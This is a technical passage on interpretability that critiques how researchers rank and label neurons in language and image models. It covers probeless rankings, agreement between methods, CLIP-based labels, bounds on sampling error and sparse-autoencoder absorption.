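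The success rate rises with the number of translated units and then levels off. The table gives the rate at that point for layer 12 of multilingual BERT, with the number of units in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
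| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The team tested 24 combinations of attribute and layer in this model. The probeless ranking had the highest rate in 19 of them, the linear ranking in five and the Gaussian ranking in none. In XLM-R, the probeless ranking had the highest rate in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, and the two tied in the other five.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probeless ranking tends to find units that the model uses, but their test favours this ranking. Translation moves each unit by a multiple of the difference between two means, and the probeless ranking sorts units by the size of that difference. When an attribute has two values, the top k probeless units are the k units with the largest differences, which gives this ranking an advantage even if the units play no special role. The probeless ranking also caused more unrelated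 errors than the other rankings, as larger changes would. In a sense, this repeats the problem with probes, because the test again shares a component with one of the rankings. A fairer test would move each ranking's units by the same total amount.

The comparison between the other two rankings is less affected, because neither sorts units by their means. The linear ranking had a higher success rate than the Gaussian one in 20 of the 24 combinations in multilingual BERT, yet the Gaussian ranking had been better for probing small sets of units. A Gaussian probe can use a unit whose activations only vary more for one value of the concept than for another, and shifting such a unit's mean may not change the word. The reversal is good evidence that the best units for probing are not always the best for controlling the model.

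### Agreement between methods as a test

Fan and colleagues also doubted that a probe's accuracy could measure the quality of a ranking. They trained linear probes to recognize one part of speech at a time, using the BERT units that several methods ranked highest. Half of the words belonged to that part of speech, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Units kept | Random units | Probeless | Ridge |
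|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| 50 | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 70 | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 92% | 96% | 98% |

Ridge ranks units by the weights of a linear probe with an L2 penalty, so it unsurprisingly does best when another linear probe is used to evaluate the rankings. More worryingly, a set of 30 random units achieves more than two thirds of Ridge's improvement over guessing (31 points out of 45), even though it shares only about one unit with any given top 30. With 100 units, the difference between a random set and the best ranking shrinks to six points. Part of this is saturation, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the same ceiling can hide changes when researchers probe a model during training.

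Fan and colleagues attribute the high accuracy of random units to memorization. Random units could also do well because information about parts of speech is spread over most of the layer. A control task on the same random units would help distinguish these explanations, because a probe that succeeds by memorizing should also do well on random labels.

Their alternative is to compare the methods with each other, on the assumption that units found by several methods are more likely to be correct. They used six methods: probeless, IoU, the Gaussian ranking, and three linear probes with an L1 penalty (Lasso), an L2 penalty (Ridge) or both (LCA). They kept the top s units, with s = 10, 30 and 50, in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. If S_i is the set from method i and M is the number of methods, the first measure is the average Jaccard overlap with the others:

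$$\text{AvgOverlap}_i=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}$$

This treats a method's first choice and its fiftieth alike. The second measure, NeuronVote, takes the order into account. Each of the other methods gives a unit s points minus its position in that method's list, and the s units with the most points form a consensus set S_best. The score is the overlap with that set:

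$$\text{NeuronVote}_i=\frac{|S_i\cap S_{\text{best}}|}{|S_i\cup S_{\text{best}}|}$$

The table gives both scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the three values of s and layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
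| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every method agrees with the others far more than a random ranking does, and the probeless ranking agrees most. Ridge, which had the highest probe accuracy, is in the middle.

### Do the methods share 60% of their units?

In BERT, the rankings from probeless and LCA overlapped by 66% and those from Lasso and LCA by up to 64%, but Ridge overlapped by at most 29% with any other method. The statement in the study's abstract that the methods share over 60% of their rankings describes the closest pairs.

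The average overlaps are much lower, at 0.269 for the best method and 0.20 across all six. Jaccard overlap is smaller than the share of common units, though. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their units, so 0.269 corresponds to about 42% and 0.20 to about 33%. A typical pair of methods is still far below 60%.

Fan and colleagues also recalculated NeuronVote with fewer voters. When only one method votes, the score is that method's overlap with the method under test, so readers can check individual pairs.

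| | LCA | Lasso | IoU | Ridge | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| LCA | | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lasso | | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

These figures are somewhat higher than the published averages, perhaps because they cover different layers. An overlap of 0.43 means that two sets share 60% of their units. Every pair among Probeless, LCA and Lasso exceeds 0.43, and no other pair is close to it. The claim is therefore roughly right for these three methods but wrong for the six as a group.

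### When the majority is wrong

Fan and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to their approach, which is that several similar methods can form a "lobby" and outscore a correct one. Suppose three of five methods are variants of one idea and select the same ten wrong units, while the other two each select ten correct units and have eight in common. Each wrong method gets an AvgOverlap of (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The two correct methods have an overlap of 8/12 with each other and zero with the rest, so each gets only 0.17.

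LCA and Lasso could inflate each other's scores, since LCA is Lasso with a second penalty. Fan and colleagues compared LCA with probeless using all 15 combinations of the other four methods as voters. Probeless won 12 times and LCA three times, twice by a narrow margin. Lasso was among the voters each time LCA won, which may reflect their similarity, but the effect is too small to explain why probeless ranks first. A new method can also score higher because it resembles an existing one, without anyone noticing. To demonstrate their framework, Fan and colleagues added a method that divides the difference of means by the range of the unit's activations. Its ranking overlapped most with that of probeless, which uses the same difference.

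Low agreement doesn't show that a method is wrong. The Gaussian ranking has the lowest agreement by a wide margin, although for small sets it gave the linear probe better units than the linear ranking did. A greedy search avoids units that duplicate each other, while methods that score each unit separately tend to collect them, so the two kinds would disagree even if both worked perfectly. Similarly, the NeuronVote score of LCA in BERT falls from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while that of probeless hardly changes. Fan and colleagues suspect that units in the last layer are highly correlated, in which case small details of the data can decide which of several similar units an L1 penalty keeps.

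Agreement between methods also can't reveal errors that the methods share. All six received the same labels, so if a labelling model had mistaken wolves for dogs, as in the worked calculation, they would probably have agreed on the wolf units. Agreement is therefore best used to find out how much a result depends on the choice of score, not as a substitute for testing whether the units are correct.

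### Ten units that can detect bad grammar

Random units are surprisingly informative in much larger models too. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognize grammatical sentences in six models with one to nine billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained the probes to tell the originals from the copies. They then tested the probes on other kinds of sentences, including the pairs in BLiMP. A probe on the best layer of each model scored the correct sentence higher in 80% to 88% of these pairs.

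To find out whether a few units are responsible, they trained an L1-penalized probe on all layers together. They strengthened the penalty until only a chosen share of the units, from 0.5% down to 0.01%, still had a nonzero weight. Then they trained a new probe on these units alone and compared it with probes trained on 30 random sets of the same size.

The probe still worked well with 0.01% of the units, or about ten, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that grammaticality could be localized to a handful of neurons. But probes on the random sets also worked. The selected units did better, especially in very small sets, so the ranking did find units with more information than most.

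This doesn't mean the information sits in those ten units. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.01% is about 14 of 131,072 units, and a random set of 14 has only about a 0.15% chance of including even one of the selected units. The random probes must therefore have found the information elsewhere in the model. The team concludes that the signal is spread over most layers, with a disproportionate share in a small subset.

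An accurate probe on a small set of units shows that the set is sufficient for telling good grammar from bad. Localization in the usual sense also requires that other units carry much less of the information, which the accuracy of the selected set can't show. The minimum check is a comparison with random sets of the same size, because high accuracy means little if random units do nearly as well. A stricter test would remove the selected units and train a new probe on all the others. If the new probe were nearly as accurate, the selected units would be a convenient place to read the information but not the only place it is stored. Refitting the first probe on resampled sentences would also show whether it selects the same ten units again, which is doubtful when so many others carry the information.

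## Image concepts labelled by another model

Labelling 10,000 pictures for 1,000 concepts by hand would take 10 million yes-or-no judgments. Network Dissection relied on human labels for everything except colours, which limited it to the concepts in Broden. Researchers who wanted more concepts, or concepts that nobody had outlined by hand, began to label pictures with a second neural network. This takes very little human work, but the labels include the second network's mistakes.

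### How CLIP and SigLIP supply labels

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, and training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together. To find out how well "curly fur" fits a picture, a researcher calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is high if they point in similar directions. The concept can be any phrase, and no one has to look at the picture.

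CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, uses these matches to name units. It runs the same pictures through CLIP and through the network under study, then gives each unit the concept whose matches fit the unit's activations best. The list of concepts can contain 20,000 English words. Its score is a variant of WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information. If c(x) is the probability that picture x shows the concept, Yan and colleagues write this score as

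$$\text{WPMI}=\underset{\text{unit on}}{\text{mean}}\,\log c(x)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\Bigl(\underset{\text{all pictures}}{\text{mean}}\,c(x)\Bigr)$$

The second term penalizes concepts that fit many pictures. Suppose that "dog" has a probability of 0.8 on every picture that activates a unit and an average probability of 0.05 over all pictures. For "animal", these values are 0.95 and 0.4. With λ = 1, "dog" scores 2.8 and "animal" scores 0.9, but with λ = 0, "animal" scores higher. The unit's name changes from "animal" to "dog" when λ rises above about 0.08, even though the network and the labels stay the same.

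A cosine only ranks matches, whereas SigLIP's probabilities can replace human labels directly. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP in this way in 2024.

### One doubtful label and one misnamed unit

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a label goes wrong. Its method derived two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", from the pictures that most activate unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18.

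They then used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make new pictures from each description and ran these through ResNet-18. A new picture counted as a success if it activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the original pictures did. The share of successes, which they call the activation rate, was 98% for curly coats but only 26% for beards.

The likely cause is that the two features occur together. If the dogs in the top pictures have both curly coats and beards, both descriptions fit, and matching alone doesn't show which feature activates the unit. Without the second step, a researcher could have listed unit 162 as a beard detector and switched off a unit for curly coats when trying to ablate the network's beard units. The beard label isn't completely wrong, though, because 26% is far above the 1% of original pictures that pass the same cutoff. Some of the pictures generated to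 show beards may also have included curly fur.

### Does the score fall when the labels get worse?

A score is of little use for naming units if damaging the concept labels doesn't change it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this flaw. They first showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies all compare two lists of numbers, a unit's activations and values for the concept's presence on the same inputs. The evaluations differ in the score, the source of the concept values, the inputs, and whether the values refer to whole inputs or to single pixels or words.

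The motivating example has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets activates on the first three. In a common evaluation, people see the pictures that activate a unit and judge whether a description fits. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three pictures, so both get a perfect score. The reverse measure, the share of pictures with the concept that activate the unit, is 100% for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU is highest for "pet", at 1, followed by 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

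To test this systematically, the team started from correct labels and damaged them in two ways. For the missing-labels test, they deleted each positive label with probability one half. For the extra-labels test, they kept all positive labels and added false ones to random inputs until the number of positive labels had roughly doubled. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and, for each one, counted the units where it fell by more than 0.001. They used units and linear probes from eight settings, plus simulated units that match their concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests.

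Each of the 11 scores that clearly failed decreased for less than 65% of the real units in at least one test. The table gives this percentage for some of the scores.

| Score | Half of the labels removed | Labels doubled at random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
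| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the first score recall and the second precision, while Yan and colleagues swap the names. The AUC here is the one from the worked calculation, called "inverse AUC" in the 2025 tests. Cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also passed. Two other scores were borderline, including WPMI, which passed with some settings and failed with others.

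Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on the one picture in 1,000 that shows a giraffe, and 0 on the rest. If half of the giraffe labels disappear, the pictures that are still labelled all show giraffes, so their mean activation stays at 1. The unlabelled giraffes raise the mean of the other pictures from 0 to 0.0005, so the difference of means is still 0.9995. But IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, because pictures with neither a label nor an active unit don't count towards it.

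The choice of inputs can also make a good score fail. Correlation failed when calculated on 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, a shortcut that earlier studies of language models had used. On this sample, correlation fell for only 60% of units when the labels doubled.

These failures occur when choosing a concept for a given unit. As in the worked calculation, a difference of means can still rank units correctly for one fixed concept if the label errors are random. A passing score also doesn't reveal errors in a real study. IoU falls when the labels get worse, but a researcher who has only CLIP's labels can't know what the IoU would have been with correct ones.

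In a second test, the team used units whose correct concept they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. They scored all pairs of units and concepts and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and the difference of means 0.70. The share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit reached 0.80, almost as high as IoU, although this measure had failed the missing-labels test. A score that fails a sanity check can therefore still be useful when the list contains few concepts that are too narrow.

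### What generated pictures can check

Ji and colleagues extend the check on unit 162 to whole layers. They keep a unit only if the 99th percentile of its activations is more than ten times the median, which removes units without a clear preference. They crop each unit's 20 most activating pictures to the most active region and sort the crops into clusters, because one unit can respond to several things. They then use CLIP to get two descriptions per cluster and test each description with generated pictures.

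In ResNet-50, the descriptions that remained had a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. Part of this lead arises because the team discards every description with an activation rate below the initial mean and then averages the rest. For example, four descriptions with rates of 95%, 90%, 70% and 30% have a mean of 71%, and dropping the last two raises it to 92.5% without improving any description. Without this verification step, the mean was 73%, so about 13 of the 28 points between the team's method and CLIP-Dissect depend on this step. Removing units without a clear preference may raise the mean further.

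The activation rate is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the unit, a measure that failed the missing-labels test. It can expose a wrong description, such as "small round beards", but not one that is too narrow. For example, a unit for pets would score 100% for "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that evaluations based on generated pictures have this bias in general, because a prompt provides incomplete labels.

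A low activation rate doesn't always mean that the description is wrong. For a network trained on satellite images, the mean fell to 75%, and the generated pictures looked very different from real aerial views. The check also isn't fully independent of CLIP, since Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder and may make some of the same errors.

### Masks from the network under study

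An earlier method, *HINT* (2022), avoids both hand-drawn outlines and CLIP. Wang, Lee and Qi designed it to find units for broad concepts such as "mammal" in classifiers trained only on narrow classes such as "Husky". They took the broader concepts from WordNet, a database that links narrow terms to broader ones.

The method locates a concept in a picture with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each position affects the network's output for that concept. It calculates the map from gradients at the layer being studied and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Positions at 0.5 or above count as the concept and the rest as background. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations at the concept's positions from those of other concepts and the background.

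This classifier is the concept encoder, and its weights could be used to rank units. HINT instead ranks them by Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint result among participants. HINT picks a random group of units, trains the classifier with and without one further unit, and records how much the output changes. The unit's score is the average change over many groups, so a unit that is useless alone but helpful in combination can score high.

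The team compared these rankings by training new classifiers on 20 VGG19 units chosen by Shapley value, by classifier weight or at random. The classifiers had to locate people, birds, animals and whole objects in another collection of pictures, and those using units chosen by Shapley value did best. This shows that the ranking contains useful information, but the test favours Shapley values because they already measure how much a unit helps a retrained classifier.

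In another experiment, they trained classifiers for "animal" on different fractions of a layer's units, from the top 10% to the top 80%, and tested them on photographs of birds. The table gives the share of photographs in which the predicted box around the bird had an IoU above 0.5 with the correct one.

| Units kept | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
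| 20% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 55.8% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| 80% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% |

VGG16 ranks first when only the top 10% of units are used, and ResNet50 ranks first at every wider cut. Wang, Lee and Qi conclude that few units in VGG16 are responsible for animals but most units in ResNet50 are. The results fit this conclusion, but they would also fit if almost any 10% of the units in the VGG16 layer were enough. Testing random sets of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for BERT.

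Another drawback of using the network's own saliency as a label is that the mask marks what affects the output, which may not be the object. If a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water around them, the mask will include water, and the search will return water units for "boat". HINT's classifier for "bird" also responded mistakenly to the wheels of cars. Unit 199 contributed strongly to both "bird" and "car", so listing it as a bird unit would describe only part of what it does.

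### Concept vectors that include the surroundings

A linear concept classifier has one weight for each unit, and these weights form a concept vector. If the vector captures something besides the concept, a ranking of units based on it will too. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues examined this in networks that find objects in pictures in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024). They traced the part of the network's computation that lies along a concept vector back to the pixels, and measured how much of it fell inside the outline people had drawn around the concept.

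The comparison covered three kinds of vectors. The first, a concept activation vector, comes from a classifier that only learns whether a picture contains the concept. The second, PatCAV, uses the covariance between activations and labels, and its simplified version is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. The third, Net2Vec, learns from outlines of the concept. For most concepts, Net2Vec was the most accurate at the best layer. PatCAV tended to highlight other parts of the object and the background when these were correlated with the concept, though it did best for "plant".

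The human labels were correct, but a label for a whole picture doesn't show where the wheel is, so anything that usually appears with wheels also helps to predict it. The classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, and for the first kind of vector it did not track how well the vector localized the concept. The vectors for "wheel" also seemed to favour wheels of a certain size and orientation on certain vehicles.

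A vector that includes the surroundings may still be faithful to the network. Tracing detections of people in the same way showed that surfboards, skis and stop signs had contributed. A unit that responds to surfboards can therefore matter for detecting people, but "person" would be a misleading name for it.

Similar objects can also have similar concept vectors. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, trained a separate vector for each picture and grouped the vectors by similarity. In DETR, an object-detection network, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. One group mixed bicycles with motorcycles, and another capybaras with bears. The team names labelling errors as a prominent cause. If one vehicle is labelled both "car" and "truck", the two outlines are almost identical, and so are the resulting vectors.

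The overlap matters for localization because similar vectors produce similar rankings. The top units for "truck" may be mostly the same as those for "car". A single vector for each concept would also hide how much individual pictures vary. Mikriukov and colleagues found that vectors for nearby and distant cars can form separate groups, so an average over all cars may describe neither group well.

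An encoder's starting weights can also affect the result. In one layer of the detector YOLOv5, the learned vector had no overlap with the concept's outline in 73% of the test samples when all its weights started at one, compared with 22% when they started at zero. A researcher who tried only the first setting might have concluded that the layer hardly represents these concepts.

### How much a limited sample can establish

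Some errors come only from having too few pictures. Yan and colleagues derived limits on these errors by treating unit naming as the reverse of ordinary training. Training searches for a network whose output matches a fixed concept, while naming searches for a concept that matches a unit in a fixed network. In both cases, the best match on a sample may score well partly by luck, and the theory that limits this effect in training can be adapted to naming.

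Start with a single concept and call its estimated similarity to the unit ŝ and its true similarity, over all possible pictures, s. Let r(δ) be a margin that the error exceeds with a probability of at most δ. With |C| concepts, the probability that at least one of the errors exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If each concept is allowed a probability of only δ/|C|, the sum is δ. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

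$$|\hat s_c-s_c|\le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)\quad\text{for every concept } c \text{ on the list}$$

Because this holds for all concepts at once, it also holds for the concept with the highest score, even though the researcher chose it after seeing the data. The chosen concept's true similarity is at most 2r below that of the best concept, since the chosen concept's score may be up to r too high and the best concept's score up to r too low.

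The size of r depends on the score. For accuracy on n pictures, and for IoU, it is

$$r_{\text{accuracy}}(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad r_{\text{IoU}}(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_{\cup}}}$$

where n_∪ is the number of pictures in which the unit is on or the concept is present. All other pictures drop out of the IoU, so they don't make it more precise.

With 10,000 pictures, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, δ/|C| is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and ln(2/0.00005) is 10.6. For accuracy, the margin is r = √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023. If only 500 pictures count for the IoU, r = √(10.6/1,000) ≈ 0.10. The long list of concepts adds fairly little to these margins. For accuracy, the margin would be 0.014 with a single concept and 0.026 with 20,000.

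IoU can distinguish a real concept from an absent one better than accuracy can, even though its margin of error is wider. In one of the team's simulations, a unit is on for 5% of pictures, the concept is present in 5%, and both are true for 3%. The concept's accuracy is 96%. A concept that is never present would have an accuracy of 95%, because it matches the unit on every picture where the unit is off. This difference of 0.01 is well within the margin of error. The IoU is 0.43 for the real concept and 0 for the absent one, a difference much larger than the IoU margins of about 0.09 and 0.10.

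However, the limit for IoU is too loose to be useful for many hidden units. Labels in Network Dissection typically had an IoU of 0.03 to 0.05, so a guarantee that the chosen concept is at most 0.2 worse than the best one rules out almost nothing. Reducing r to 0.01 would take about 53,000 pictures that count. Network Dissection has millions of pixels, but they can't simply replace pictures in the formula because neighbouring pixels are not independent samples.

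AUC has a similar problem with rare concepts. Its margin at the same settings is 0.05 if the concept appears in half the pictures and 0.23 if it appears in 1%. These are upper limits, and typical errors may be much smaller. In the simulations, the errors shrank with the square root of the number of pictures, as the theory predicts.

### A set of concepts instead of one

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to report how uncertain a label is, using a bootstrap. They draw 100 samples from the original pictures, each as large as the original collection. They draw with replacement, so a sample can contain some pictures several times and others not at all. They label the unit on each sample and collect the most frequent concepts until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the label is "signage" in 70 runs, "slogan" in 20, "billboard" in 8 and two other words in one each, the set contains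 the first three.

The accompanying theorem gives a minimum probability that the set includes the correct concept, though the published formula doesn't match the last line of its proof. The argument is that if the set covers 95 runs and doesn't include the correct concept, at least 95 runs must have gone wrong. This is very unlikely if each run has only a small probability of error.

The guarantee requires the correct concept to be on the list and to have a higher true similarity than every other concept, by a margin Δ. For IoU with 500 pictures that count and 1,000 concepts, the limit on the error probability of one run is

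$$p=2{,}000\,e^{-250\Delta^2}$$

When the lead is 0.2, p is 9%, but when the lead is below about 0.17, the formula gives a value above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Near-synonyms on the list cause the same problem, because "dog" and "puppy" may have almost equal scores.

The argument also depends on the runs being independent samples of new pictures, but they all draw from the same collection. If that collection happens to favour "slogan" over "signage", most of the runs will too. The sets are therefore more useful as a description of how sensitive a label is to the sample than as a strict guarantee.

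For that purpose they are informative. The table compares CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection in three image networks.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs won by the most frequent concept, CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Runs won by the most frequent concept, Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
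| Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Network Dissection is more stable than CLIP-Dissect in two of the networks and much less stable in the third, so human-drawn outlines don't ensure a stable label. The two methods use different scores, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the labels. In one test, 100 bootstrap runs added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's computing time, because the activations stay the same and only the matching has to be repeated.

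### Errors that the guarantees leave out

In all of these results, the "true" similarity is what the same labelling method would give on unlimited pictures. If SigLIP labels wolves as dogs, like the labelling model in the worked calculation, the theory guarantees only a good estimate of how well a unit matches SigLIP's "dog" labels.

The bootstrap also can't detect these labelling errors. Each resample contains roughly the original proportion of wolves mislabelled as dogs, so a wolf unit could get the label "dog" in nearly all of the 100 runs. The resulting set would contain only "dog", and the label would appear as certain as possible.

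The guarantees also assume that the pictures are a random sample of those the conclusion should apply to. Yan and colleagues warn of a unit in a model for chest X-rays that seems to detect clouded lungs but responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the disease always occur together in the sample, more X-rays from the same source will not help determine which one the unit responds to, but X-rays that show one without the other would.

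## Sparse autoencoders: when the units themselves are learned

A faulty probe or labelling model can misrank a network's units, but it doesn't change which units exist. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces those units with learned latents, so its errors change the list of candidates as well as their order. If no latent matches the concept, no scoring method or cutoff can find one.

### How an SAE produces latents

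Researchers accept this risk because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE has many more latents than the layer has neurons, in the hope that each latent will stand for one thing. The two common versions calculate the latents z from a vector of activations h as follows:

$$\text{ReLU: } z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(h-b)+b_e\bigr),\qquad \text{TopK: } z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{TopK}(W_e(h-b)+b_e)\bigr)$$

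ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Both versions then reconstruct the activations as ĥ = W_d z + b. Each latent has a row in W_e, which determines when it is active, and a column in W_d, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The row and the column can represent different things.

Training the ReLU version minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' activations, so a higher λ leaves fewer latents active. The TopK version doesn't need this penalty because it keeps only the k highest scores for each input.

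This k is separate from the cutoff applied to a ranking of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) uses SAEs with about 131,000 latents per layer, at most 32 of which are active on any token. It then uses separate cutoffs to pick out 540 of the model's two million latents as specific to one language. Those cutoffs only affect which latents are reported, but a different k would mean training new SAEs with different latents.

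### How many concept latents does CLIP have?

Counts of "concept neurons" in an SAE depend heavily on the cutoffs. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents on CLIP's 768-dimensional image vectors. They named each latent by comparing its column in W_d with CLIP's text vectors for common caption words, so the names rely on CLIP's matching of images and text.

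They set three conditions for a valid match. The cosine similarity between latent and word has to exceed 0.42, which removes weak matches. The best word has to match at least twice as well as the second best, which removes latents that fit several words. Each latent keeps only its best word, so that "bird" and "birdie" don't count as two concepts. The table shows how many matches remain in four of the SAEs with 12,288 latents.

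| SAE | Similarity above 0.42 | Above 0.42, one word per latent | Best word twice as good as the second | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 4,719 | 1,259 | 857 | 197 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 888 | 167 | 1,523 | 126 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 3,765 | 1,046 | 175 | 31 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 247 | 63 | 47 | 2 |

With half as many latents, the last ReLU setting gave 351 matches above 0.42 and 8 that met all conditions.

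Zaigrajew and colleagues describe all of these as counts of neurons, but the first column probably counts words. They report the pass rates for the smallest SAEs as shares of 37,445, although those SAEs have only 6,144 latents. Their word list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which could all match the same latent. This would explain why the count falls from 4,719 to 1,259 when each latent can keep only one word.

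The conditions also change which SAE looks best. The ReLU model with λ = 0.03 has more than four times as many matches as the TopK model with k = 256 when only similarity counts, but a quarter as many when all the conditions apply. The rule about the second-best word is a doubtful test, because a latent that matches "blue" at 0.6 and "blau" at 0.5 fails it, even though it clearly stands for one colour. Adding translations to the word list would reduce the count without any change to the SAE.

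Even the 0.42 threshold depends on whether the bias b is subtracted from the text vectors. When the team subtracted it, as the original version of the method does, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2, yet more than 95% of the words had the same best latent. The team chose not to subtract the bias after checking matches by hand, which is reasonable, but at this threshold a choice that hardly affects the ranking determines whether there are thousands of matches or almost none.

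An SAE can also reconstruct its input well and still have few named latents. Among the SAEs with 6,144 latents, the ReLU model with λ = 0.001 left only 0.2% of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained but had just 8 matches that met all conditions, while the TopK model with k = 64 left 17% unexplained and had 238 such matches.

### Absorption: latents that miss part of their concept

Spelling is a good test of SAEs because the correct labels are known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that represent a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B, Google's language model. In one SAE, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1-score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it activates on, is 0.81. But it is inactive on the word "short", which the model can spell. Instead, latent 1085 is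 active, which responds only to variants of "short".

The team checked whether latent 1085 also carries the first letter. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the team removed the "S" direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

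Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It results from training the SAE to use few latents. Because the word "short" always starts with S, the SAE can represent the word and its first letter with two latents or with one latent that points in a combined direction. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and both have a strength of 1. Two latents, each with an activation of 1, add a total of 2 to the penalty, whereas one combined latent needs an activation of √2 and adds about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the single latent.

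They confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with the first, present in 25%. The first latent became inactive whenever the second feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the first feature. Its column in W_d was still exactly right, so checking only the latent's direction would not have revealed the gap.

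Absorption causes localization to miss latents. If variants of "short" make up 1% of all S-words, latent 1085 cannot have an IoU above 0.01 with "starts with S", so almost any cutoff would exclude it. A researcher who ablated latent 6510 would find no effect on "short" and might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter for that word.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption. It counts a case only if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest, so it misses cases where the effect is spread across several latents.

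### When other latents switch a latent off

In a TopK SAE, a latent can have a positive score and still be set to zero because k others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this relative activation, as opposed to the absolute activation of a ReLU latent, which depends only on its own score. For fixed scores, they show how the number of errors E changes:

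$$E_{\text{TopK}}=E_{\text{ReLU}}+\text{true positives removed}-\text{false positives removed}$$

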